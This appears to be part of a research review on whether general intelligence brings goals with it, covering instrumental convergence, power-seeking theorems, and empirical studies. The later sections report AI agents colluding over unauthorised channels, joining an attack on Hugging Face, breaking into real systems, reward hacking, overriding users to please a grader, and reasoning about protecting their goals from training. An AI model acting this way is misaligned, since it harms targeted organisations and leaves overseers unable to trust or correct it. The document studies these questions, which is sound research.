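Separate code would take whatever actions were needed, and a guardrail would hold back dangerous answers. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not:

withhold the answer if log(odds of harm with it) − log(odds of harm without it) > α

where α is a limit that people set. If an answer raised the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, the odds would rise about a thousandfold and the left side would be about 6.9, using natural logarithms.

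Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain assumptions hold. They argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that all help to bring it about, and that such coordinated errors are rare when nothing in training favours them. For example, if each of 50 answers had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong in the required way, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 50 being wrong in that way would be one in 10⁵⁰. But a hidden goal would make the errors depend on each other, so the argument holds only if training does not push the system towards such a goal. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and someone could still use the Predictor inside an agent.

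A working Scientist AI that could master unfamiliar fields as well as people do would refute the strict implication claim. It would be better evidence than an ordinary chat assistant, because its developers would have tried to remove the influence of both human drives and the pressure to please. By late 2026 the project had produced this mathematical framework, but the paper states what the labelling of data must achieve without giving a completed algorithm for it. The proof concerns safety, so only a trained system can show how general its intelligence would be. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components. Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany has announced 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.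 In November Be Giant described the system as one that researchers were still building.

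## The case that general intelligence brings goals with it

Until somebody trains a system like Scientist AI and finds out how general it is, people can judge the implication claim only by argument. Four arguments for it are common, and writers often run them together:

- By definition, general intelligence includes having goals.
- Training a system to do long and difficult tasks will give it goals.
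- A system with almost any goal has reason to seek survival and resources too.
- People will build AI that pursues goals because it is more useful.

Even if all four arguments succeeded, they would support different conclusions. A machine might have a final goal or only an instrumental one, or it might show only goal-directed behaviour, working skilfully towards whatever someone has assigned.

### Taking animals as the model

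In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the environment supplies the goals. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, instead takes living agents as the model. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf", rather than to serve a user, in almost every situation it meets there, including very novel ones. He considers drives essential and thinks specific ones, such as avoiding risk or seeking dominance, grow out of basic ones, above all self-preservation.

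Anyone who accepts this definition has to accept the implication claim, and the goals in question are final ones. But the definition doesn't determine what engineers will build. A machine that could learn law, chemistry and carpentry without caring what happened to it would not be generally intelligent in Minai's sense, but it could still do the work in those fields.

Minai also makes a practical argument, using the example of a robot waiter. Nobody can list in advance everything that might happen in a restaurant, so the robot has to work out its own sub-goals as it goes. He lists thirteen attributes it would need, including creativity, imagination and the motivation to pursue goals it has generated itself. He thinks a robot with anything less would be worse than useless, because it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. But a robot with all thirteen could also deceive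 and disobey. He concludes that people can never fully control AGI and should expect it to behave about as well as decent people and trained animals do.

The waiter does need sub-goals. If a customer knocks over a glass, it should fetch a cloth without waiting for an order. But it does this to clean up the spill, which is part of its job of looking after customers. The example supports instrumental goals, and Minai relies on animals to extend the argument to drives such as self-preservation. An animal that doesn't look after itself dies, but the restaurant can have its robot repaired. Today's AI agents also set themselves many sub-goals during a day-long software project, though nobody gave them anything like hunger.

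### Goals that training leaves behind

Richard Ngo gives reasons to expect that the training most likely to produce general intelligence will also select for agency. In a complex environment, an agent that considers the distant effects of its actions will usually do better than one that doesn't. If agents were trained to run a simulated shop for a year, one that ordered stock only when the shelves were empty would earn less than one that ordered early for Christmas, so training that rewarded profit would favour planning. Adding competitors would strengthen this effect, because the agent would have to change its plans whenever they interfered.

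The argument so far supports only goal-directed conduct. But training can also leave an agent with a goal that nobody chose, as in the hypothetical case of the red doors, and researchers have seen this happen in simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe another that learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. In this way training can turn an instrumental goal, pursued as a means to something else, into something like a final one.

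Ngo thinks an AI's goals may also become broader in scale than the tasks it was trained on. No training task will be as large or as long as the tasks people will want AI to do, so training will not select directly for worldwide ambitions. Evolution did not select directly for them in people either, because our ancestors gained nothing by caring what happened on other continents or several centuries later. Yet some people now devote their lives to changing the whole world through science, business or politics.

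Ngo argues that agents frame their goals in concepts, which broaden to fit new circumstances. People whose ancestors cared about their standing in a small band can care about their reputation among strangers in a hundred countries. Similarly, an agent that was rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might learn the goal of gathering as many resources as possible, anywhere. Ngo adds that developers will want an AI's goals to broaden somewhat, because an AI that runs a company has to consider worldwide consequences years ahead.

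The human case is good evidence that goals can expand beyond what the process that produced them favored, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Most people never try to influence the next century, and schools, books and governments have usually widened the ambitions of those who do. A language model learns about such ambitions from its training text, which might make its own goals easier to widen, but that text also contains a great deal about moderation.

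Thorstad thinks that mistakes like the key collector's become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it explained why that would be a bad strategy. He is probably right that a broadly capable system would not make such a crude mistake. But a system may be able to explain what its developers wanted without wanting it too, just as a gambler can explain why he should stop and still keep gambling.

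There is also a more mathematical argument that rationality alone gives a system goals. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. It would pay a penny to swap juice for coffee, a second to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. It would then have the drink it started with and three pennies less. According to the argument, advanced AI will not let anyone exploit it like this, only systems that maximise expected utility are safe from such exploitation, and those systems have goals. Bales and colleagues report that recent work disputes the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility. Even if the link held, the conclusion would be weak, because a system can maximise expected utility as trivially as Drexler's translator does.

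### Whether AlphaZero could come to want more

Some writers have suggested that a specialised system could acquire broad goals just by becoming more intelligent. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that this cannot happen. On their account, an agent's desires determine what it aims for, and its beliefs guide it there. An agent can improve its beliefs by observing the world, for example by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining, but this cannot make it want rain. That desire could come from one it already has, such as wanting its garden to grow. Otherwise it has to come from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

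They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it makes the rabbit want to eat salad when it believes salad is nearby, and want other things in other situations. AlphaZero's desire, as they describe it, is to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. This can give it a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to make paper clips. It does not even want to win chess matches, because if it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. An agent cannot derive a desire that is more productive than the ones it started with, so AlphaZero will remain a specialist however well it plays.

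If this is right, more intelligence does not by itself give a machine broader goals, which counts against the implication claim. Jebari and Lundborg allow that a machine could have broad goals from the start. They imagine Iron Ore AI, which desires to turn ore into pig iron but is too limited to do much about it. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns of ore under people's houses and starts planning how to remove the people. Jebari and Lundborg doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but they do not argue the point at length.

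Ngo replied that Jebari and Lundborg's argument covers only one of two ways to acquire a desire, in which an agent works out a means to something it already wants. Something can also change the agent itself, and this must be possible, since otherwise no AI could acquire its first desire in any field. A network that will play the video game StarCraft starts with random connection strengths and wants nothing, and training adjusts it until it tries to win. Jebari and Lundborg could call training an outside influence, but Ngo answered that this depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the network and its training procedure count as one system, that system starts without general agency and may end up with it, provided the environment is complex enough.

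This is a good reply, because all of today's leading models got their abilities from training. Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion then applies only to a finished system whose desires stay fixed while its reasoning improves.

Even that conclusion is doubtful in the case of AlphaZero. Jebari and Lundborg define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. By this definition, if AlphaZero desired a winning position and believed that more computing power would help, it would be disposed to get more. It does not do so because it has no beliefs about computers and can only choose moves. Its limits may therefore lie in its beliefs rather than its goal, and a better understanding of the world would give it a much wider range of instrumental goals.

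They consider a similar objection about a robot lawnmower that might learn to remove a tree because fallen sticks get in its way. They answer that people credit machines with broader desires than the machines have. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may have no desire to clean the room, only an instruction to turn when it bumps into something. Ngo would say that such a machine has no desires at all. Either way, a system without a goal cannot get one from knowledge, although knowledge can broaden the means to a goal it already has.

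### Orthogonality

Nick Bostrom's case for expecting AI to have dangerous goals combines two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to an end, and this skill does not favour one end over another. A superintelligent machine's final goal might be to cure diseases, make paper clips or, in an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

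The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, but it leaves open whether an intelligent system has any goal at all. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything, but he sets the question aside and grants that it will have desires. Bales and colleagues point out that both of Bostrom's theses assume that AI systems have goals, and think this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. Orthogonality also makes it a little harder to argue that general intelligence brings goals with it. If intelligence does not favour any particular final goal, a machine's final goal has to come from somewhere else, such as its training or its builders.

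Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that general intelligence of the kind that could threaten humanity would include the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. A machine with this ability would aim for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal for long. Bales and colleagues answer that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. These people show that broad intelligence and terrible goals can go together. But this dispute is about which goals an intelligent machine would keep, so it assumes that the machine already has goals to reflect on.

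### Why different goals might need the same means

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives Stuart Russell's illustration that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel sometimes.

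The thesis accounts only for instrumental goals, and only in a system that already has some other goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the coffee, but not afterwards. Staying on is therefore not the robot's own goal in the sense used here, unless the robot also has some goal that lasts.

People who want very different things in life nearly all want money, which seems to confirm the thesis. But their evolved drives could explain this without any reasoning about means. People can also be evidence against the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis tends to treat an intelligent agent as having one overriding goal that determines everything else, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no such goal.

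### Gallow's agent with random desires

Bostrom argues that if something would be useful to have, agents will probably pursue it. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take. If a machine's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

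To test whether agents would pursue such things, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that her desires are random. Each possible outcome has a number for how much she wants it, and there is no reason to expect one outcome's number to be higher than another's. If Sia has a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is gathering resources and the other is sitting still. With more options, or a series of choices, some biases appear.

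- Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, and averages are usually less extreme than single numbers, so her best option will more often be a certain outcome. Her worst option will too.
- She tends to keep her options open. Suppose she can have one of five prizes, which become available one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80 per cent chance that she will wait.
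- In many simple cases she tends to keep her desires. Suppose that with her present desires she could choose either of two prizes, but that if she changed them she would certainly choose the first. There are then three possible outcomes, and keeping her desires gives her a choice of two. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

He finds no similar bias towards survival, resources or technology. A tendency to keep options open can even work against self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so she will probably play.

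Bales and colleagues point out that his negative results assume random desires, when the goals of real systems will depend on how people train them. Another objection is that none of his models contains an action much like gathering resources, and that results about a single choice are irrelevant because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Both objections are fair. Sia, whose desires are random, is as likely to want her own death as anything else, but few companies would train an AI to want that. They train AI to complete tasks, and staying in operation helps with most of those tasks. This makes convergence more plausible, but only because of what people choose to train AI to do.

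Tarsney partly defends convergence in more general terms. He also starts from random goals and assumes the agent maximises expected utility, and concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. If one path leaves an agent with a choice of tea, coffee or juice and another leaves only tea, it has no reason to take the second path, whatever it likes to drink. But if one path offers tea or coffee and the other juice or milk, nobody can predict which it will take without knowing its tastes. Many real choices are like this, so convergence often predicts nothing. An agent repairing a website doesn't usually have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, but Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that do, since almost any outcome would then be within their reach.

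Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to pursue anything it wants. This seems right about an agent whose goal fades, but less convincing about one that can see the change coming. A woman saving for her daughter's education has a good reason to refuse a pill that would make her want only to gamble, because she still cares about her daughter when she decides.

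In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, the explanation also needs to say what it is being compared with. Buying a lottery ticket makes someone more likely to become rich than doing nothing does, but less likely than investing the money sensibly does.

### Thorstad and the theorems about power

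Thorstad separates three claims: that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things, and that they will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that countries may want power without wanting to destroy all their competitors. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that it takes substantial further assumptions to get from the usefulness of survival to AI that people cannot safely switch off.

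These criticisms address predictions of catastrophe, which depend on the most extreme of Thorstad's three claims. The implication claim requires much less, since a machine that wanted a modest income and obeyed the law would have goals of its own without threatening humanity. His criticism of the mathematics is more relevant here, because it concerns whether anyone can predict an agent's goals by counting the possible ones.

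Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a large class of simplified environments, most possible goals favour keeping options open. They define the power of a situation roughly as how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best total reward the agent can get − reward for where it is now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get compared with immediate ones. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, when rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

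For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which is permanent, or enter a room and settle in whichever of three other states has the highest reward. Each possible goal assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states in a different order, and only the final state's reward counts. Shutdown gets the 4 in a quarter of these orderings, so avoiding shutdown is best under three quarters of the goals.

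Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 30 states and the room still has three, the best state will be in Dreamland 30 times out of 33. Most AI agents might then go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remove. Or they might realise that its states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict their behaviour. Thorstad also doubts that the number of possible bad goals shows how likely an agent is to have one. He points out that having many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street does not make him likely to harm her.

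He is right about the counting, but the coffee robot example does not depend on it. Dreamland has no coffee to deliver, so a robot whose goal is to deliver coffee will stay out, for the same reason it will avoid being switched off. Instrumental convergence is therefore plausible for agents whose goals concern the outside world. Gallow and Thorstad both conclude that the argument needs a premise about what the agents want, and this example supports them.

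### A test during training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it is a natural place to look for instrumental convergence. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its later training. In the last stage, the model worked on problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. The researchers gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 tasks, which tested for things like evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained that kind of reasoning.

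| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers are preferred | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate stopped rising and ended at less than half of where it began, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not always strengthen such tendencies. This counts against a simple version of the argument from training, but not against Ngo's version. That version concerns agents that act over long periods, whereas a mathematics problem ends with an answer, and neither money nor survival helps to solve it.

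The figures are also rough. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of responses on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, not much better than a coin toss. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a version that reasoned at length might have run out of space before it said what it would do. A model can also write about avoiding shutdown without having the goal of avoiding it.

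### Why people build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only gives advice will lose out to AI that acts. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that remove the person will do better. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from and which calculations to run. For example, a program that diagnoses patients from a fixed set of results will do worse than one that can order whichever test would distinguish between the two most likely diseases.

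Tarsney thinks it is an open question whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but that people will probably choose to build agents because agents can replace human labour. Ngo suggests that even a question-answering system would be more useful if it had the goal of helping its users understand the world. The prediction that people would build agents has held up well, since the strongest AI systems now work as agents.

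Customers mostly want goal-directed conduct. Someone who pays an agent to repair a website wants a working website, and doesn't want the agent to start pursuing something else halfway through. Demand therefore favours agents that work unsupervised, but discourages most goals of their own. There are exceptions. For example, a company may want a security agent to watch its network for years, and a goal that persists through thousands of separate tasks begins to look like the agent's own, even though somebody assigned it.

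Commercial pressure to build AI agents also comes from buyers and sellers, so it doesn't show that general intelligence requires goals. If every government banned AI agents, broadly capable systems without goals would be just as possible, whether as collections of services like Drexler's or as predictors like Bengio's. Gwern's point about learning is more relevant to the claim that general intelligence implies goals, because it connects being capable with making choices. But a program that orders a blood test to settle a diagnosis is pursuing an instrumental goal on behalf of whoever asked for the diagnosis.

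### How much depends on the human example

Minai's argument depends most on the example of humans, or at least animals, because without it there would be no reason to include drives in the definition of general intelligence. Ngo's suggestion that goals will widen also depends heavily on the human example, since the agents that hoarded keys and shields show only that agents can keep pursuing small goals after those goals stop being useful. The pressure towards planning does not depend on the human example, since researchers could discover it by training agents to run simulated shops, without studying humans.

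Instrumental convergence would also hold if there were no people, because it is about means and ends. The human example may even make it harder to judge. People who have saved money for an uncertain future find convergence obvious, and people who think about their own scruples find its extreme conclusions absurd, but neither reaction is good evidence about a machine with a different history. The argument from demand requires human customers, but it would work just as well if their goals were unrelated to their intelligence.

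The arguments that rely least on the human example mostly fail to show that a machine would have goals of its own. Demand for AI can explain why a machine would pursue someone else's goal. Instrumental convergence can explain why it would seek the means to a goal, but assumes it already has one. The argument from training is the exception, because training can leave a system with a lasting goal that nobody chose. How often that happens in broadly capable systems depends on what people train them to do, and researchers can find out only by examining the systems.

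## Goal-directed behaviour in existing AI systems

Researchers can save copies of an AI system at different stages of training, give two copies opposite beliefs, or rerun one from the same moment with a single sentence changed. Nobody could do this to a person. If someone could do it to the office worker, they could easily find out whether she stays late to get the promotion or because she is afraid of her manager. People show only that general intelligence and goals can occur together, whereas researchers can use experiments on AI systems to try to find out what the goals depend on.

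### How broad the systems are

The implication claim is about systems with broad abilities, so whether a chess program has goals would have little bearing on it. One measure of breadth is the Remote Labor Index, the percentage of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent and the other models in the comparison scored between 18 and 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

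These models are broad enough that evidence about their goals is relevant. But if they turn out to have no goals, a defender of the implication claim can answer that they are not yet general enough. The index partly supports that answer, since even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an agent has the task of speeding up a website. It learns that its server will shut down at midnight, and it copies itself to another one. It may have pursued its assigned goal too far, since it cannot finish the job if it is switched off. It may have imitated human writing, which includes many stories about robots that escape. Or training may have given it a lasting goal of staying in operation. These explanations predict different things if researchers change the situation:

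| Explanation | With a different task | With the same situation in unfamiliar words | In versions from different stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal pursued too far | Copies itself only if this helps the new task | Still copies itself | Does so more as it becomes more persistent |
| Imitation of human writing | Copies itself if the scene resembles a familiar story | Does so less | Does so from early on, once it has learned from the writing |
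| Goal acquired in later training | Copies itself even at some cost to the task | Still copies itself | Does so more as that training continues |

The explanations can also combine. A model might learn a pattern from stories, and later training might strengthen it until it guides the model's choices in every context.

In simulations with models from six companies, Anthropic distinguishes between a model that obeys a harmful request and one that "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model. This distinction is useful for sorting behaviour, but attributing an action to the model's own motivation does not establish why the model acted that way.

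### Consistent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues asked in *Utility Engineering* (2025) whether language models only parrot opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. They tested whether a utility function could account for the choices models made in a wide range of scenarios. No utility function fits circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences for about a quarter of such trios, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued gambles by their expected utility.

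Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. They conclude that value systems emerge in these models, and that adjusting the models' outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them as they become more autonomous.

The results are good evidence that the models do not answer at random, but imitation can also be coherent. An actor playing a miser can make consistent choices about money all evening without being a miser. A more capable model should also be better at keeping up a consistent character, so both explanations predict that coherence will rise with ability. The model also gives up nothing by answering, so its answers may not show how it would act. Many people sincerely say that they value exercise but do not take any. Moreover, someone with no preference can still choose an answer when a question offers only two.

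Watching what a model does when nobody has asked about its preferences would be more informative. Researchers could give an agent a series of unrelated jobs in which it could get the outcome it prefers only by doing the job slightly worse. If it regularly did the job worse to get that outcome, however the researchers worded the jobs, the preference would be guiding its actions and would count as a goal of its own.

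### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, and their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used AI to sort the reasons that 100 of the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could give several:

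| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, but the agents' main reason is fairly clear. OpenAI had set them a test, and they were trying to find out how to pass it. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but over 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time still joined. In most of this, the agents seem to have pursued an assigned goal too far. The 700 agents are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of one or two models, and copies of a model share the same training.

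A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blames the test itself. The commenter says that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way, and that impossible tasks reliably get agents to cheat. This explains why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why some of them gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked.

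One of these agents, which called itself KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail, then tried to delay. Another agent argued that KAM1196A had already spoiled its chances and that the experiment's result could help hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the resources it had left, but that going ahead would be fairer, and it apparently decided to keep its promise.

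Nobody had asked the agents to help each other. They may have been imitating people, who write a great deal about loyalty, promises and gut feelings. Training may also have encouraged cooperation, since OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The sacrifice may also have been small. An agent in a similar position wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

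Researchers could learn more by checking whether agents with a good chance of passing would also give up that chance, and whether earlier versions of the model behaved the same way before they had contact with other agents. METR could not check either, because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine what "motives" lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

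Four incidents at Anthropic are simpler to interpret, because each agent worked alone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, and none of the models tried to hide what it was doing. The company attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

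In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that it was dealing with real systems in about 1 per cent of its steps.

Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. An explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

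A reminder to stay within the task also worked, but only briefly. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier.

These results also fit Mythos 5 pursuing an assigned goal too far. If it had a lasting goal of breaking into systems, a single reminder should not have stopped it so often. A person who reads evidence this selectively usually wants something, but a language model could do it just because it is continuing a text, which by then was a long record of an attack. However, when Anthropic gave the same record to other models, Claude Opus 5 stopped every time, compared with about 23 per cent of the time for Mythos 5, so the difference must come from the models.

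Anthropic made a more direct comparison using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack. Anthropic also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for a high score (reward hacking), and this variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. The two versions were presumably about equally intelligent, so the training made the difference. This result counts against the idea that such conduct comes from intelligence alone. No study of healthy adults could separate intelligence from goals in this way.

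### Working for the grader

An agent that tries to fool its grader (the automated process that scores its work) may be doing its task badly, or it may have acquired the goal of scoring well. These explanations are hard to tell apart because graders usually reward what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The researchers, most of whom work at the safety laboratory Apollo Research or at OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved during a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training.

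The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Each copy then did a coding job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

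| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies had the same task, so the assigned goal alone cannot explain the difference between them. Human writing cannot fully explain it either, because the early version had learned from the same writing and showed only about a fifth of the effect. A series of coding tests makes it unlikely that the late version had simply become better at acting on anything it read in the documents. As training went on, the model increasingly used the programming style that the documents indicated the grader preferred. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over the same period when the documents described a disagreement between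 two parties other than the grader.

In an example that Højmark and colleagues picked out from the same training run, a user asks for an odd number, but an attached note reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model decides to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

This is the best evidence so far that a broadly capable system can acquire something like a goal of its own. Nobody assigned the goal of pleasing the grader, yet it can override a user's request, and it carries over from honesty to programming style. However, it does little to support the implication claim, because the effect grew with a particular kind of training, which suggests that the goal came from the training rather than from general intelligence. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, trained in reward hacking. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86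 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The size of the effect varied between tests, and the saved versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Reading a model's reasoning does not always help. OpenAI reports that by the end of this kind of training, some reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

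### Protecting goals from training

A model could protect itself from further change by pleasing its grader, since training mostly alters behaviour that scores badly. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a LessWrong post, refers to evidence that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions, and that some describe these as future versions of themselves.

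A model that tries to pass its goals on to later versions may be serving its developers, as an employee might leave notes so that her successor follows company policy. It may be imitating the many articles and forum posts about AI systems that protect their goals during training. Or it may have acquired goals that it is disposed to keep. If it resisted a change that its developers had openly asked for, the first explanation would become much less likely. Researchers could use the method from the promise experiment to test whether the model's reasoning affects its behaviour or is merely recited. They could give one copy documents saying that training can alter a model's goals, and another copy documents saying that it can't. If the copies acted alike, the reasoning would probably have no effect on what the model did.

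A model's stated reasons may not reveal its goals either. Suppose that during training a model believes one answer is right but expects its trainers to reward another. It gives the rewarded answer, reasoning that this will keep its honesty from being trained away. A model that cared about its honesty and a model that cared only about its score could both make this choice, so we could not distinguish them from one such episode. A better test would let the model protect its honesty only by accepting a lower score.

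Models can protect a goal that someone gives them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a December 2024 finding that several leading models were capable of scheming when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This supports instrumental convergence in systems that already have a goal. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the finding is not evidence that the models had goals of their own.

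### Learning from people who have goals

Even if a language model clearly had lasting goals, it would add little to the evidence from humans that intelligence and goals arise together. It learned from the writing of people who had goals, so it would not be an independent example.

The same problem affects evidence that a model has no goals. People also write about obedient servants and patient assistants, and developers train models to behave somewhat like them. A model that never shows ambition may be imitating someone who has none. A model that really lacked goals would be a counterexample to the strict implication claim, whatever the reason it lacked them. But it would be poor evidence about whether general intelligence tends to produce goals in systems that nobody has trained to be unambitious.

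The confound matters much less for the claim that an AI can have its own goals, because a lasting goal would still guide a model's choices even if the model had learned it from novels.

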